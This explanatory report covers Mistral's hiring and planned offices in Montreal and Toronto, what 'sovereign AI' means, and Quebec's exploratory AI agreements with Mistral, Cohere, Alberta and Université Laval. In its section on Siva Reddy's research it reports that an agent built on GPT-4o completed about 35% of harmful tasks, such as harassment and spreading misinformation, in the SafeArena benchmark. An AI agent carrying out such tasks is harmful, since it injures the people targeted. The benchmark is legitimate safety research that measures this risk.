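# Mistral's expansion into Canada and the market for sovereign AI

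## What is Mistral, and what does "sovereign AI" mean?

Mistral is a French company that develops artificial intelligence (AI) models and sells them to businesses and governments. In autumn 2026 it was hiring in Canada for researchers, software developers, sales staff, and engineers who install and adapt its technology inside customers' organisations, and it planned offices in Montreal and Toronto. When *French firm Mistral is hiring in Canada* (Hemmadi, 2026) reported this on 1 October, the company had announced only one Canadian engagement, a non-binding agreement with the Quebec government. Mistral calls its products "sovereign AI", which roughly means AI that the customer can control.

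### From free downloads to government contracts

Three French researchers, Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, founded Mistral in Paris in April 2023. They had met as students at the École polytechnique and had since worked for American-owned companies, Mensch at Google DeepMind and the other two at Meta. Mensch became chief executive, Lample chief scientist and Lacroix chief technology officer. According to *Putting frontier AI in everyone's hands*, Mistral's account of its origins, the founders thought large technology firms were closing off their work, and they wanted a European company that would stay open.

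Mistral's first employee joined on 5 June 2023, and the company raised €105 million eight days later, before it had released anything. In September it posted a public download link for Mistral 7B, a small language model, under a licence that allowed free commercial use. Free downloads earn nothing by themselves, and within months Mistral was also withholding some models. Customers could use Mistral Large, released in February 2024, but could not download it. The company's policy on its largest models has changed several times since. It published Large 2 in July 2024 but required commercial users to obtain a separate licence, let anyone use Large 3 commercially from December 2025, and wrote its own licence for Large 4 in October 2026.

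Governments took an interest in Mistral early. Singapore's defence ministry wrote to the company when it had about 20 staff, according to Ang (2026) in *Mistral opens Asia-Pacific headquarters in Singapore, betting on 'sovereign AI'*. Mistral has since added rented computing capacity and tools for building custom models, and it now presents itself as a supplier of "mission-critical AI for enterprises and governments". It lists the French defence ministry, the European Patent Office and HSBC among its clients. Mistral reported having over 125 large corporate customers in *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*, its September 2026 announcement of a funding round that valued it at more than €21 billion.

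### Models, weights and where they run

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces text in reply, such as a summary, a translation or software code. Nearly all of it consists of numbers, known as weights or parameters, which the developer sets by training. During training, the program predicts what comes next in enormous amounts of text, and a procedure gradually adjusts the numbers to improve the predictions. Mistral's flagship, Mistral Large 4 (nicknamed "Le Chonk"), has one trillion parameters, of which about 49 billion are active at any one step. Mistral trained it over roughly two months on 4,000 Nvidia chips in its own European data centres, according to *Mistral debuts Large 4 'Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026).

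Once training ends, the weights are a file, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. At one byte per parameter, the file for a model of this size takes up a terabyte. That is more than the memory of any single AI chip, so several chips have to work together.

Most people use AI models without having a copy of the weights. They go through a website or, if they are building software, an API, an interface that sends each request to a model running on someone else's computers and returns the answer. This is convenient and requires no special hardware. But every request sends the customer's text to the provider, and the provider can change the model, raise the price or close the account.

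An open-weight model is one whose weights others can download and run under a licence. Euronews' *Mistral releases latest AI model for download* (2026) reported the release of Large 4 in this form on 29 October. Open weights matter to anyone worried about losing access mainly because a developer cannot recall a file that customers have already copied, though the licence still sets conditions on its use. People often loosely call such models "open source", but a developer can publish weights without publishing the training data or the code needed to rebuild the model. Mistral, in *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* (2026), counts "the ability to see inside a model" among the benefits of open weights. This is true in a limited sense, because an engineer can examine and test the weights, but they are numbers and contain no readable list of rules.

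Where the model runs is a separate choice. On-premises operation means running it on computers that the customer owns or directly controls. A private cloud is a closed-off part of a cloud provider's data centre, reserved for one customer. Mistral advertises both on its home page, along with a service that it hosts itself. *Announcing AI for Citizens*, its offer to governments, adds data centres that Mistral runs with local partners. In August 2026 the company said that most of its customers ran its models "inside their own data centers and cloud environments". Those are rather different situations, because a customer's "own" cloud environment may well be in a data centre that Amazon or Microsoft operates.

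Customers do not need open weights to run a model on their own premises, either. In 2025 Mistral offered Medium 3 for installation on customers' own computers without publishing its weights. In such cases, the contract determines what the customer may do with the copy.

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a customer's own data. A bank, for example, might fine-tune a model on its past compliance files so that the model learns the bank's categories and phrasing. This produces a new set of weights and costs far less than training a model from scratch. Whoever stores those weights holds whatever the model has learned from the data. States can build on open-weight models in a similar way. Ang notes that Singapore's national research programme built the latest version of SEA-LION, its model for South-East Asian languages, on Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company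 Alibaba.

### Four questions inside one phrase

In this report, sovereign AI means AI that a state or organisation can run, adapt and keep using without depending on a supplier or government it does not control. It is part of digital sovereignty, the wider aim of controlling one's data, software and computing infrastructure. Others use the term much more loosely. The Alliance for Innovation and Infrastructure's *Sovereignty Gap in Compute* (2026) observes that "sovereign" appears in investor presentations, procurement documents and agreements between nations, with a different meaning in each.

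A paper on the website of CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, divides sovereign AI into computing infrastructure, data and models. Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, who work at Oxford and Aalto universities, look only at computing power, and ask how much of it is located in a country, which country's companies own it, and whose chips it uses. The most useful approach for a buyer seems to be to combine the two and ask where the data is stored, which countries' laws apply to the operator, who holds the model's weights, and who supplies the chips. Sellers often merge these questions, but a good answer to one is little help in judging the others.

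Storage is the easiest to arrange and check. A contract can require that files stay in a data centre in a given country. Processing has to be checked separately, because text sent to a model may leave the place where the files are stored. As of August 2026, customers of Mistral's hosted service could choose to run the model in Europe or the United States, but not in Canada.

Which laws apply to an operator depends on where it does business as well as where its machines are. The United States and China both have laws that oblige companies to hand over data wherever they store it. In 2018, the Government of Canada's *Data Sovereignty and Public Cloud* acknowledged that a cloud provider with foreign operations could have to comply with a foreign warrant or subpoena for government data, under some laws without notifying Ottawa. The government's *Digital Sovereignty*, a framework from autumn 2025,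 adds that even using a Canadian supplier that stores data in Canada does not guarantee that the data is beyond the reach of foreign courts. It says the government has full legal control only when it delivers the service itself or uses providers that operate entirely under Canadian jurisdiction. The framework also reports that the government found no documented cases of foreign governments seeking Canadian enterprises' data from suppliers. This is only partly reassuring, because such requests do not always become known.

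Control of the weights determines who can withdraw or alter a model. Demand for sovereign AI comes partly from a fear that the country where a system is made could switch it off or manipulate it (Hemmadi, 2025). A customer that runs the weights on its own machines is much less exposed to this risk than one that depends on an API. Governments also care about the content of models' answers. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of South Korea, where GPT-4, a model from the American company OpenAI, described ownership of the Dokdo islands as disputed between Korea and Japan. This contradicted the Korean government's position and spurred efforts to build Korean models. Anyone who holds a model's weights can retrain it to answer such questions differently, for better or worse.

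Almost every buyer still depends on foreign suppliers for advanced AI chips, most of which come from US companies. "Today, there is no equivalent in Europe," Lacroix said at a conference that Gerut (2026) covered in June in *'Getting control where we can'*. This dependence differs from the others because a chip maker does not ordinarily see its customers' data, and installed chips keep working after a quarrel between governments. But export controls could later prevent the customer from getting replacements, more capacity or software updates.

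Suppose a provincial health ministry keeps its records in a data centre near Toronto that an American cloud company operates. The ministry's staff query the records through an American developer's API, and the developer's model runs in the same data centre. A vendor could call this arrangement sovereign because every record stays in Canada, but a US court could order the cloud company to produce the records, the developer could retire the model, and the chips come from Nvidia. If the ministry instead downloaded an open-weight model and ran it on its own servers with its own staff, it would hold a copy of the weights and no foreign company would operate the system, though the ministry would still buy chips from Nvidia.

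The ministry has far more control in the second arrangement than in the first, but not complete control, so sovereign AI is best treated as a matter of degree. The CSET paper argues that full sovereignty is economically and technologically out of reach for most nations, and the Government of Canada calls complete digital autonomy "impossible" for itself.

The meaning of "sovereign AI" also depends on whose sovereignty is at stake. Yew and colleagues point out that Indigenous nations in Canada have asserted rights to own and control their data against the federal government since 1998. A system that satisfies Ottawa on all four questions might therefore not satisfy a First Nation on any of them.

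### A policy aim and a brand

Governments treat sovereignty as a policy goal. Montréal International's *Mistral AI selects Montréal for its Canadian hub* (2026) quotes official wording that Quebec's agreement with Mistral is meant to inform the province's thinking on "digital sovereignty" and "technological autonomy". For Mistral, sovereignty is also a line of business. The company calls itself "#1 in Sovereign AI" on its home page, and when it released the weights of Large 4 it said that it was "defining the sovereign AI category". Mensch has also made the political case, telling France's National Assembly in May 2026 that the country should not become a "vassal state" of the United States.

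In its September funding announcement, Mistral set out its own definition of sovereign AI as four dimensions of control: data that stays inside the organisation's boundaries, models the customer can control and customise, private and predictable computing power, and working systems the customer can control and audit. (A month earlier it had listed three foundations, in different words.) These are sensible things to want, and they overlap with the questions of storage and weights, but none concerns whose law applies to the operator or who makes the chips. The list describes an organisation's control over its own systems, which a firm in Ohio could buy as readily as a ministry in Quebec. Lacroix seems content with this reading. "It's not really about not being American," he told the June conference, though he added that a European supplier is "seen as more neutral".

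Large technology companies now sell sovereignty too, a pitch Mistral did not invent. Tech Policy Press, an online magazine, calls this "sovereignty as a service" and quotes Nvidia's chief executive as saying that every country needs sovereign AI. Nvidia is a shareholder in Mistral and made the chips on which Mistral trained Large 4, so it profits from the demand for independence even though its chips are the part that buyers find hardest to replace.

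Yew and colleagues think this trade risks letting private companies define sovereignty on their own terms. They compare it with the concessions under which American and British oil companies operated in the Middle East in the twentieth century, which gave foreign firms exclusive rights over land that formally belonged to a sovereign state. They concede that the comparison is imperfect, since the oil companies came for a resource the host country already had, whereas AI companies say they are bringing one. Still, they argue that a seller can extract something valuable through a sale, especially data. They recommend, among other things, measuring how much technology actually passes to the buyer. Open weights do better on that measure than an API, provided the buyer has the staff and machines to use them.

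## What is Mistral setting up in Canada?

Mistral had made its first hire in Montreal by September 2025. It chose the city for its first Canadian office in June 2026, and by October it was planning another in Toronto. It has not published a Canadian headcount, and it had not named any Canadian company as a customer by 1 October 2026.

### From a first hire to two planned offices

Mensch, the chief executive, came to Montreal in September 2025 to speak at All In, an AI conference. He said in an interview that the company had hired its first person in the city and would recruit engineers and sales and marketing staff there, as Hemmadi reported in *France's Mistral AI is making a push for Canadian talent and business* (2025) on 23 September. Mensch also met potential clients from financial services the same day and had more meetings planned for the next.

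Two more reports followed on 31 October. In *Cohere and Mistral see the upside*, Hemmadi (2025) quoted an interview from the same September visit, in which Mensch called it "an asset" that Mistral was neither American nor Chinese. The television channel CP24 (2025) interviewed Marjorie Janiewicz, Mistral's chief revenue officer, and introduced the company as looking for talent and business in Canada. Neither report contained a new commitment, but they show that Mistral was pitching itself to Canadians well before it had an agreement with any government there.

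In June 2026, the month Quebec announced its non-binding agreement with Mistral, the company told a gathering of Montreal business and political figures that it would open its first Canadian office in the city. Montréal International, which promotes the region to foreign investors, reported the decision on 25 June and summarised a *La Presse* interview with Audrey Herblin-Stoop, Mistral's senior vice-president for global affairs. Her reasons were faster growth in Canada, the supply of qualified people, and partnerships with local organisations such as Mila, Montreal's AI research institute.

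Montréal International's company profile, *Mistral*, dates Mistral's presence in the region from 2026, although Mensch mentioned a Montreal employee in September 2025. The agency is probably counting from the office or the Quebec agreement.

Janiewicz spoke at All In in September 2026, a year after Mensch's visit, and gave an interview on the sidelines. By then the plan included Toronto, an obvious base for a company selling to financial firms because most of Canada's largest banks have their head offices there. Both offices were still only planned when Hemmadi published the interview on 1 October. Mistral is also expanding outside Canada, and in November it opened a regional headquarters in Singapore, as Ang reported.

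### The jobs

Most of Mistral's job advertisements for Montreal in the first half of 2026 were for roles working with customers.

One of Mistral's earliest Canadian job advertisements was for an "AI deployment strategist", a post between sales and installation. Mistral AI's *AI Deployment Strategist* advertisement presented it as the first such job in Canada, and the company had stopped taking applications by late August. A second strategist post, based in Montreal but covering Canada, appeared in June. According to Mistral AI's *AI Deployment Strategist* listing for the Montreal post, the strategist runs workshops for a customer's executives, helps them plan what to use AI for, and organises pilot projects. The strategist is also supposed to expand the account afterwards, so a good part of the job is selling.

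Mistral also wanted forward-deployed engineers, who install and adapt its technology inside a customer's organisation. Mistral AI's *Applied AI, Forward Deployed Machine Learning Engineer* (2026) was posted on 21 March and had closed by late August. Mistral may have filled the job or withdrawn it. That spring the company was also looking for someone senior to lead these engineers. The duties in Mistral AI's *Applied AI, Technical Lead, Forward Deployed AI Engineer* include mentoring teams and managing projects, which suggests that Mistral expected to have several engineers in Montreal and enough work for them.

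The job site listing *Mistral AI · MLOps / Infrastructure Engineer*, which appeared on 17 June, has a Montreal opening for a systems engineer in high-performance computing, meaning the large clusters of chips on which developers train and run models. The job covers both the United States and Canada. The listing is some evidence that the Montreal staff will do more than serve local clients. One advertisement doesn't show that Mistral is about to build a Canadian data centre, however, and two months later its hosted service still offered customers no Canadian location.

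None of these five advertisements was for a researcher or a conventional salesperson. Mensch said in 2025 that he would hire sales and marketing staff in Montreal, and Hemmadi reported in October 2026 that the company was recruiting sales staff, researchers, developers and forward-deployed engineers in Canada. Research therefore seems to be the newer part of the plan.

Canada does not appear to have been a large part of Mistral's recruitment that autumn. On 8 September, *Careers at Mistral AI*, a job board run by Mistral's American investor a16z, listed 190 openings worldwide. The 25 newest were in places such as Paris, London, Munich, Stockholm, Dubai and Palo Alto. None showed a Canadian location, though the board shortens long lists of places, so a Canadian option could be hidden in one or two of them. Two of the 25 jobs, one looking after existing customers and the other recruiting commercial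 staff, covered all of North America. Both were based in US cities, which suggests that American offices will handle some of the Canadian business. These listings cover only about an eighth of the openings on a single day, three weeks before the October article.

The size of Mistral's Canadian operation is hard to judge without a headcount. Mistral had 1,000 employees worldwide in May 2026, according to VentureBeat. Other companies have disclosed more about their plans in Montreal. Cohere, the Toronto company that is Mistral's closest Canadian rival, opened an office for 20 people there in July 2025 (Montréal International, *Cohere opens new office in Montréal*, 2025). Ahoy, an AI company from Dubai, plans to hire 200 people and move its research and development to the city (Nichols, *Dubai's Ahoy to hire 200 in Montréal as it relocates R&D hub*, 2026). Mistral's job advertisements would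 fit an office of Cohere's size better than one of Ahoy's, but the company could have filled many jobs without advertising them publicly.

### Siva Reddy and the research team

Siva Reddy, a computer scientist at McGill University and Mila, has joined Mistral to build a research team. Reddy is known for work on how well language models handle conversation and for tests of the harm they can do.

Reddy, Danqi Chen and Christopher Manning published CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, in 2019. A program reads a passage and answers a series of questions about it, many of which make sense only in light of the earlier ones. After "Who visited the farm?", the next question might be "When?" The test contains about 127,000 questions from 8,000 conversations. The best system the researchers tried scored about 65 out of 100, against 89 for people. Models have long since overtaken those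 early systems, but any assistant that deals with the public still needs this basic ability to follow a conversation.

*StereoSet*, which Moin Nadeem, Anna Bethke and Reddy released in 2020, measures whether language models have absorbed stereotypes about gender, profession, race and religion. Each item gives a model a stereotypical, an anti-stereotypical and a meaningless way to complete a text. A good, unbiased model would rarely prefer the meaningless option and would choose the other two equally often. Without the meaningless option, a model that picked at random would look perfectly fair. The researchers found strong stereotypical bias in all the widely used models they tested, including BERT and GPT-2.

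Reddy's more recent safety work deals with agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks for a user, such as operating a website. *SafeArena* (2025), by Ada Tur, Nicholas Meade, Reddy and colleagues, tested agents on 250 harmless tasks and 250 harmful ones, such as spreading misinformation or harassing someone, across four kinds of website. An agent based on OpenAI's GPT-4o completed about 35% of the harmful tasks. Newer models may well do better or worse, so the figure is a poor guide to the agents on sale in late 2026. The method is still relevant to Mistral, which sells agents that take over routine office work, because an agent that can complete a harmful task poses a more direct risk than a chatbot that can only describe one.

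None of this shows what the new team will study. A company can hire a safety researcher to make its products safer, to make them more capable, or because a well-known professor helps it recruit others.

### Customers without names

Janiewicz said in September 2026 that Mistral was signing up Canadian clients in financial services, energy, manufacturing and the public sector. A year earlier, Mensch said he was targeting financial services, energy, manufacturing, logistics and mining, and wanted to reach Canadian companies in industries where Mistral already had clients abroad. If both accounts are accurate, Mistral has gone from seeking Canadian customers to winning some.

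The claim about "signing up" clients is hard to check because Mistral had announced nothing beyond its exploratory agreement with the Quebec government. Janiewicz said the two sides were close to settling how Quebec would use the technology, but would not say what the uses were. Banks and energy companies often don't disclose their suppliers, so Mistral may have contracts with clients it hasn't named. But "signing up" a client could mean anything from a short paid trial to a system that thousands of employees use every day, and Mistral has not said how many clients it has or what their contracts are worth.

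Janiewicz gave examples of what Mistral could do. A bank might use its technology to automate "know-your-customer" checks, the identity checks that banks must by law run on clients, and to make fewer mistakes in them. A manufacturer or energy company might put its own designs and operating data into a model that competitors could not copy. Both uses are plausible, but neither example described work for a particular Canadian customer.

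She also said many Canadian companies were starting to see "the limits of general-purpose AI chatbots". Mensch had made a similar argument in 2025, when he said businesses found a plain chatbot disappointing. Both sell the alternative, so their view would be more convincing if a Canadian customer had said publicly what a chatbot failed to do and what Mistral's version did better.

Mistral has well-known customers in some of the same sectors elsewhere. Mensch pointed to the insurer Axa, the telecommunications company Orange and the energy company TotalEnergies. All three are large and demanding, but they are also French, and President Emmanuel Macron telephoned the heads of leading French firms to urge them to buy from Mistral, according to Hemmadi's article of 31 October 2025. A Canadian bank has no such encouragement, so the French sales are only moderate evidence of how Mistral will do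 in Toronto.

### Why Montreal?

"The talent concentration here is high," Mensch said in 2025, and this is probably the main reason Mistral chose Montreal. Much of that talent has passed through Mila, an academic centre for deep learning, the technique behind language models. Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, founded Mila, which grew out of a partnership between McGill and the Université de Montréal. It has a community of more than 1,500 people and describes itself as the largest centre of its kind in the world. Meta, Microsoft and Google DeepMind all have laboratories in the city.

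Mistral had ties to Montreal before it had an office there. According to Hemmadi, some of its scientists had trained at Mila, though they worked elsewhere, and Mensch did a short research internship at McGill in early 2014 as a master's student. The Montreal office lets Mistral recruit people who want to work on its models but do not want to move to Paris or California.

In June 2026, Herblin-Stoop named a partnership with Mila as one of Mistral's aims. Mila already has several corporate partners. Cohere and Mila announced a partnership in July 2025, under which Cohere would work with Mila's researchers (Mila, 2025). Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, gives researchers at Mila access to its systems. On 17 June 2026, about a week before the news of Mistral's office, the security technology company Giesecke+Devrient opened an AI centre inside the institute (Mila, *G+D launches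 AI Hub in Montréal to advance secure AI*, 2026). Mistral's best argument to Mila's researchers may be that it publishes the weights of many of its models, because an academic studying how a model works can do much more with the weights than with an API.

Language is the other attraction. Most businesses in Quebec must operate mainly in French, and Mistral has trained its models to handle it. Mensch acknowledged that written and spoken French differ between Quebec and France, and said he wanted to work with local governments and businesses to adapt the models. For example, *dîner* usually means the midday meal in Quebec but the evening meal in France, so an assistant trained mainly on text from France could misunderstand a patient who asks for an appointment "after *dîner*". Mistral had already adapted its technology for Singapore and for Flemish-speaking customers in Belgium, so a Quebec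 version seems feasible.

Cohere, however, is pursuing the same idea with Mila's help. The two announced in May 2026 that they would work on Quebec's language and culture in AI. Valérie Pisano, Mila's head, said the work would help test advanced models against the province's social and institutional circumstances. Being French is therefore less of an advantage for Mistral in Quebec than one might expect. A buyer could measure that advantage by testing both companies' models on the same letters, forms and recorded calls from Quebec residents.

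### Who stands to gain or lose in Montreal?

Mistral gives Montreal researchers another employer that trains its own large models, which only a handful of companies in the world do. The added competition for staff should raise pay and give graduates another reason to stay in the city. How much the city benefits depends on what work Mistral does there. If Reddy's team helps develop the main models, researchers could gain experience that is hard to get at a university. An office of mostly deployment engineers would offer good jobs but add much less to the city's research.

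Mistral will have to compete with other employers for staff. Mensch is used to recruiting from other companies when he opens an office in a new city. "We've seen the talent war," he said in 2025. "We are in the middle of it." Large laboratories can replace the people they lose more easily than a start-up with ten engineers can. University professors who spend more time at a company may have less for their students, though the students may also gain internships and access to computing power. Ahoy and Giesecke+Devrient are also expanding in the city, which will increase competition for experienced staff.

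Local companies that buy AI should benefit from having another supplier to bargain with, especially one with engineers nearby. The effect on companies that sell AI services is less clear. A small Montreal consultancy can build on Mistral's open-weight models without its help, if the licences allow it, but may also have to bid against Mistral's own engineers for the same contract. Cohere has the most to lose, since it sells similar products to the same banks and ministries. Mensch said there was room for both companies and some customers might use both.

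## What did the Quebec government sign, and does it still stand?

In June 2026 Quebec signed a non-binding agreement with Mistral to explore how provincial departments and agencies could use AI. The province did not commit to buying anything. The government that signed the agreement lost power in the 5 October election, and its successor has since dismantled the ministry responsible for it. By early December there was no public sign that the new government had cancelled the agreement or bought anything from Mistral.

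### An agreement to explore

France-Élaine Duranceau, then minister of cybersecurity and digital technology, announced the agreement. Hemmadi's October article describes it as non-binding, although the summary at the top calls it a "deal", which sounds like a sale. The government also described it modestly in the title of its announcement, as a partnership "to explore the potential of AI" in the state's digital transformation.

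The agreement aims to find ways for AI to improve public services and make the government's internal work more efficient. It is also meant to inform Quebec's thinking on digital sovereignty, technological autonomy and the "responsible integration" of AI, according to the official wording that Montréal International quotes. Mistral is therefore supposed to help Quebec decide where to use AI and how to avoid depending too heavily on the companies that supply it.

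Mistral knows a lot about both subjects, but it has a commercial interest in what Quebec concludes. For instance, its definition of sovereign AI leaves out foreign law and the source of the chips, so Quebec's officials would have to raise these issues themselves or ask someone who has nothing to sell.

It is unclear how long the agreement lasts or whether it involves money. The same minister signed a very similar agreement with Cohere that month that involves no money, so the Mistral agreement probably doesn't either.

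Both sides can still benefit from an arrangement like this. Quebec's officials can find out what current models do well before they write any specifications. Mistral learns what the province needs and can mention a Canadian government to other customers, which is useful because it has named no other client in the country. The risk for Quebec is that officials who learn about AI mainly from one company will later write their requirements around its products, perhaps without noticing. Quebec reduced this risk by talking to several suppliers.

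### Cohere, Alberta and Université Laval

Quebec announced its agreement with Cohere on 9 June. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Quebec partners with Canadian artificial intelligence company Cohere* (2026), it provides for exchanges, workshops and discussions about what AI can do in public administration, its limits, and the conditions under which the government could deploy it safely. The government said the agreement was exploratory, had no financial implications and was not a contractual commitment. BetaKit's *Cohere signs exploratory AI agreement with Québec government* calls it a memorandum of understanding (MOU), a written statement of shared intentions that usually binds neither side.

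The Cohere and Mistral agreements have almost the same purpose. Both companies are meant to help the government think about digital sovereignty and responsible use of AI, and neither has an exclusive position in Quebec. If anything, the government spoke more warmly of Cohere. It said that it had chosen Cohere partly because the company was Canadian and had offices in Montreal, whereas Mistral is not Canadian and had only planned an office there. Duranceau called Cohere "a leading Canadian player" whose advice would fit Quebec's vision of digital sovereignty.

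On 14 July Duranceau announced another agreement, a five-year one with the government of Alberta that also involves no money. AWNA's *Alberta and Quebec join forces to put AI to work* gives its formal name as the Operational Cooperation Agreement in the Field of Artificial Intelligence and describes it as an MOU. The two governments had been discussing AI since 2022, and the agreement made their cooperation official.

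Alberta and Quebec plan to share what they have learned and possibly some of the software they have built. A Canadian Press report carried by CKOM, a Saskatchewan radio station, mentions an Alberta tool that helps with budget approvals and a Quebec tool that finds cybersecurity weaknesses. "So why start from scratch, each on our own?" Duranceau asked. This could matter to AI companies in the long run. If the licence allows it, one province might use a tool that the other developed with a supplier's help, and would then have less reason to buy a new one.

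The August agreement with Université Laval, in Quebec City, is the only one of the four with a published budget. Université Laval (2026) announced on 21 August that the province will provide $2.1 million over two years and may add $1 million for a third. The money pays for a "secure and sovereign" test environment in which civil servants and academics can try out specific uses of AI. The university's Institute Intelligence and Data will help supervise the experiments and pass the results to the government.

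Christian Gagné, who directs the institute, said its researchers would evaluate how people use AI and identify its limits. Quebec cannot easily get such advice from a supplier. However, the project's budget of just over $1 million a year might pay for only a few specialists and some computing power, which is little for a government with hundreds of AI projects.

Université Laval did not name any company whose models the project would test. Open-weight models, such as many of Mistral's, would suit the project well. The province would learn more from comparing Mistral's and Cohere's models on the same government tasks than from a series of workshops with each company.

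| | Mistral | Cohere | Alberta | Université Laval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announced in 2026 | June | 9 June | 14 July | 21 August |
| Main activity | Exploring uses of AI in departments and agencies | Workshops and discussions | Sharing tools, training ideas and experience | Testing uses of AI in a secure environment |
| Duration | Unclear | Unclear | Five years | Two years, with an optional third |
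| Money from Quebec | Unclear, probably none | None | None | $2.1 million, plus a possible $1 million |
| Status | Non-binding | No contractual commitment | MOU | Agreement with government funding |

### From a memorandum to a contract

An agreement to explore AI can lead to a purchase, but only after several more steps. First, the government has to choose a use. Jonathan Kelly, an assistant deputy minister, gave an example in Le Journal de Joliette's *L'État québécois s'active sur le front de l'IA, soutient un haut fonctionnaire* (2026). An employee in a government call centre asks an AI assistant a caller's question and finds the answer faster than by searching through documents. The aim is to shorten calls and improve service.

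An agency that wanted Mistral to supply this assistant would have to decide which questions the assistant should handle, which documents it could consult, and how many wrong answers were acceptable. The agency would then probably run a pilot with a few employees and compare their calls with those of colleagues who didn't have the assistant. In September, Janiewicz, Mistral's chief revenue officer, said the two sides were close to finalising applications, referring to the choice of uses. Even if she was right, most of the work of buying a system remained.

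The next step is a privacy assessment, which Quebec law requires before a public body acquires a system that handles personal information. An assistant that reads only published guidance on parental benefits raises few privacy problems, but if it also opens the caller's file, it raises many more, and the agency would need to know where the model runs and who can read the requests. The Gouvernement du Québec's *Mesures clés IA 2024-2026*, its list of AI measures, also commits the province to following its statement of principles for the responsible use of AI by public bodies, along with its rules on cybersecurity and data management.

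The agency then has to decide how to buy. Quebec's public bodies can award small contracts directly, so Mistral could get a small paid pilot without competing. Above certain values, they must normally hold a public tender, in which any qualified company can bid. The law allows exceptions, for example in an emergency, when only one supplier can do the job because it holds exclusive rights, or when the body can show that a tender would not serve the public interest. A body using the public-interest exception generally has to publish a notice of its intention first, so that other companies can come forward.

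Mistral would struggle to get a large contract by arguing that no one else could do the work. Quebec has signed a nearly identical agreement with Cohere, which suggests that officials see at least two possible suppliers. Mistral's open weights weaken the argument further, since other companies could offer to install the same models. But Quebec could not easily exclude Mistral from a large tender for being foreign, because the trade agreement between Canada and the European Union gives European companies access to many provincial contracts.

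Only the last step, the contract, creates enforceable obligations. It would set the price and specify where the model runs, who keeps a version trained on the agency's data, who pays when the system fails, and what happens when the contract ends. Most of the control Mistral promises its customers depends on terms like these, and the June agreement could not have settled them for uses nobody had yet chosen.

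The ministry was also only one of many possible customers. By June 2026, 156 public bodies had declared at least 434 AI projects, according to Le Journal de Joliette. The projects included tools for automation, image processing, planning, prediction and help with decisions. Each body decides when an assistant is ready for the public. An agreement with a central ministry may help Mistral reach other public bodies, but it would still have to persuade each one that its product is worth buying.

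In July The Canadian Press reported that Quebec had abandoned the launch of a first AI chatbot for its main website, Québec.ca. L'Écho de Laval (2026) ran a headline that month about the province setting aside AI and automation projects in the public service. Kelly said in August that conversational assistants were still at the internal stage, and he gave no date for opening them to the public. The first uses of Mistral's technology, if any, would therefore probably be tools for civil servants.

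### Sovereignty plans and software bills

Quebec wanted more control over its technology and had recently spent far more than planned on several software projects, so it had reason to explore its options before buying.

By June 2026 the province had a new digital sovereignty plan, as BetaKit noted. It was also in the last year of a 2021 strategy for bringing AI into the public sector, which covered data security, a legal framework for AI, and employee training. Several of the agreements that followed mention sovereignty. Quebec wanted Mistral and Cohere to help it think about the subject, and the test environment at Laval is meant to strengthen the province's sovereignty. Gagné spoke of AI that would be more sovereign "technically as well as culturally", which would presumably include a good command of Quebec French.

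The province still uses American products. In July Duranceau said that Quebec was training its employees to use Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. There is a sensible case for this, since Copilot works inside Microsoft's office software and employees could start using it long before the province had chosen and tested an alternative. But each month that employees spend learning and using Copilot makes a later switch harder. A supplier such as Mistral would have to offer something clearly better than a tool civil servants already know, or do a job for which Copilot is unsuitable.

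Vass Bednar, who heads the Canadian Shield Institute, a think tank, told The Canadian Press that the Alberta agreement lacked an important discussion of digital sovereignty and Canadian infrastructure. She said that governments were looking to AI for savings but could also consider saving money by owning their email and video-call systems. She wanted them to invest in Canadian technology and rely less on American tools. Her criticism applies at least partly to the Mistral agreement too. A French model on a Quebec government server would reduce the province's dependence on American AI companies, but it would not give Quebec its own email system or help a Canadian company grow.

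Cost was the more immediate political problem. The best-known case is SAAQclic, an online service for driver's licences and vehicle registration whose launch in 2023 led to long queues at service centres. Quebec's auditor general estimated in February 2025 that the wider programme would cost at least $1.1 billion, about $500 million more than planned. Éric Caire, the first minister of cybersecurity and digital technology, resigned from cabinet a week later.

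More overruns came to light in 2026. By June, Radio-Canada had reported that four health-system software contracts had gone over budget, some of them with American companies. BetaKit suggested that the agreement with Cohere might be a way for the government to better define a possible contract before buying. The same reasoning would explain the agreement with Mistral. This is a guess about the government's motives, but a plausible one, since large software projects often go wrong because buyers sign contracts before they know what they need.

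A clerk can usually tell when a registration form in an ordinary licensing system fails to load, but a language model can give a fluent wrong answer that nobody notices. A buyer of AI therefore has to pay for people to check the answers and for testing, which must be repeated whenever the supplier changes the model. An agency that budgets only for the software could easily end up with another overrun.

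### A new government and no digital ministry

The overruns became an issue in the election campaign. On 14 September the Parti Québécois (2026) attacked rising costs in another government software project, SIFA, and blamed the governing Coalition Avenir Québec and its leader, Christine Fréchette. Marie-Claude Sarrazin, one of the two candidates who spoke to reporters that day, is now minister of justice and responsible for access to information and the protection of personal data, according to the Gouvernement du Québec's *Conseil des ministres*, the official list of cabinet members.

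AI suppliers could learn little from the parties' promises. *Élection québécoise 2026* (2026), a comparison of the platforms by the Quebec cybersecurity group Hackfest, found that none contained a proper cybersecurity plan. The Liberals had the most concrete proposals for preventing another SAAQclic, with changes to how the government manages projects, costs and suppliers. Québec solidaire, a left-wing party, wanted Quebecers' personal data stored in Quebec. The Parti Québécois promised a new cyberdefence agency and more resources for the province's privacy regulator, the Commission d'accès à l'information.

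A stronger regulator could affect Mistral more than a new agency would. With more staff to examine how public bodies use AI on personal data, it could slow down purchases. It might also help a supplier whose models can run entirely inside a government's own systems, since public bodies using those models would have fewer data transfers to explain.

The Parti Québécois took power after the vote on 5 October, and Premier Paul St-Pierre Plamondon presented his cabinet on 21 October. Anne Nguyen, the newly elected member for Prévost, north of Montreal, became minister delegate for artificial intelligence and digital matters. CIME's *Anne Nguyen hérite de 2 ministères* (2026) reported that St-Pierre Plamondon had praised her AI expertise during the campaign and thought her knowledge would be a great asset at a time of rapid technological change. Quebec had no minister with AI in their title when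 Duranceau signed the agreements.

Nguyen has less independence than Duranceau had, though, because a minister delegate works under a senior minister and does not run a department. Nguyen answers to Alain Therrien, president of the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers that oversees government spending, staff and contracting rules.

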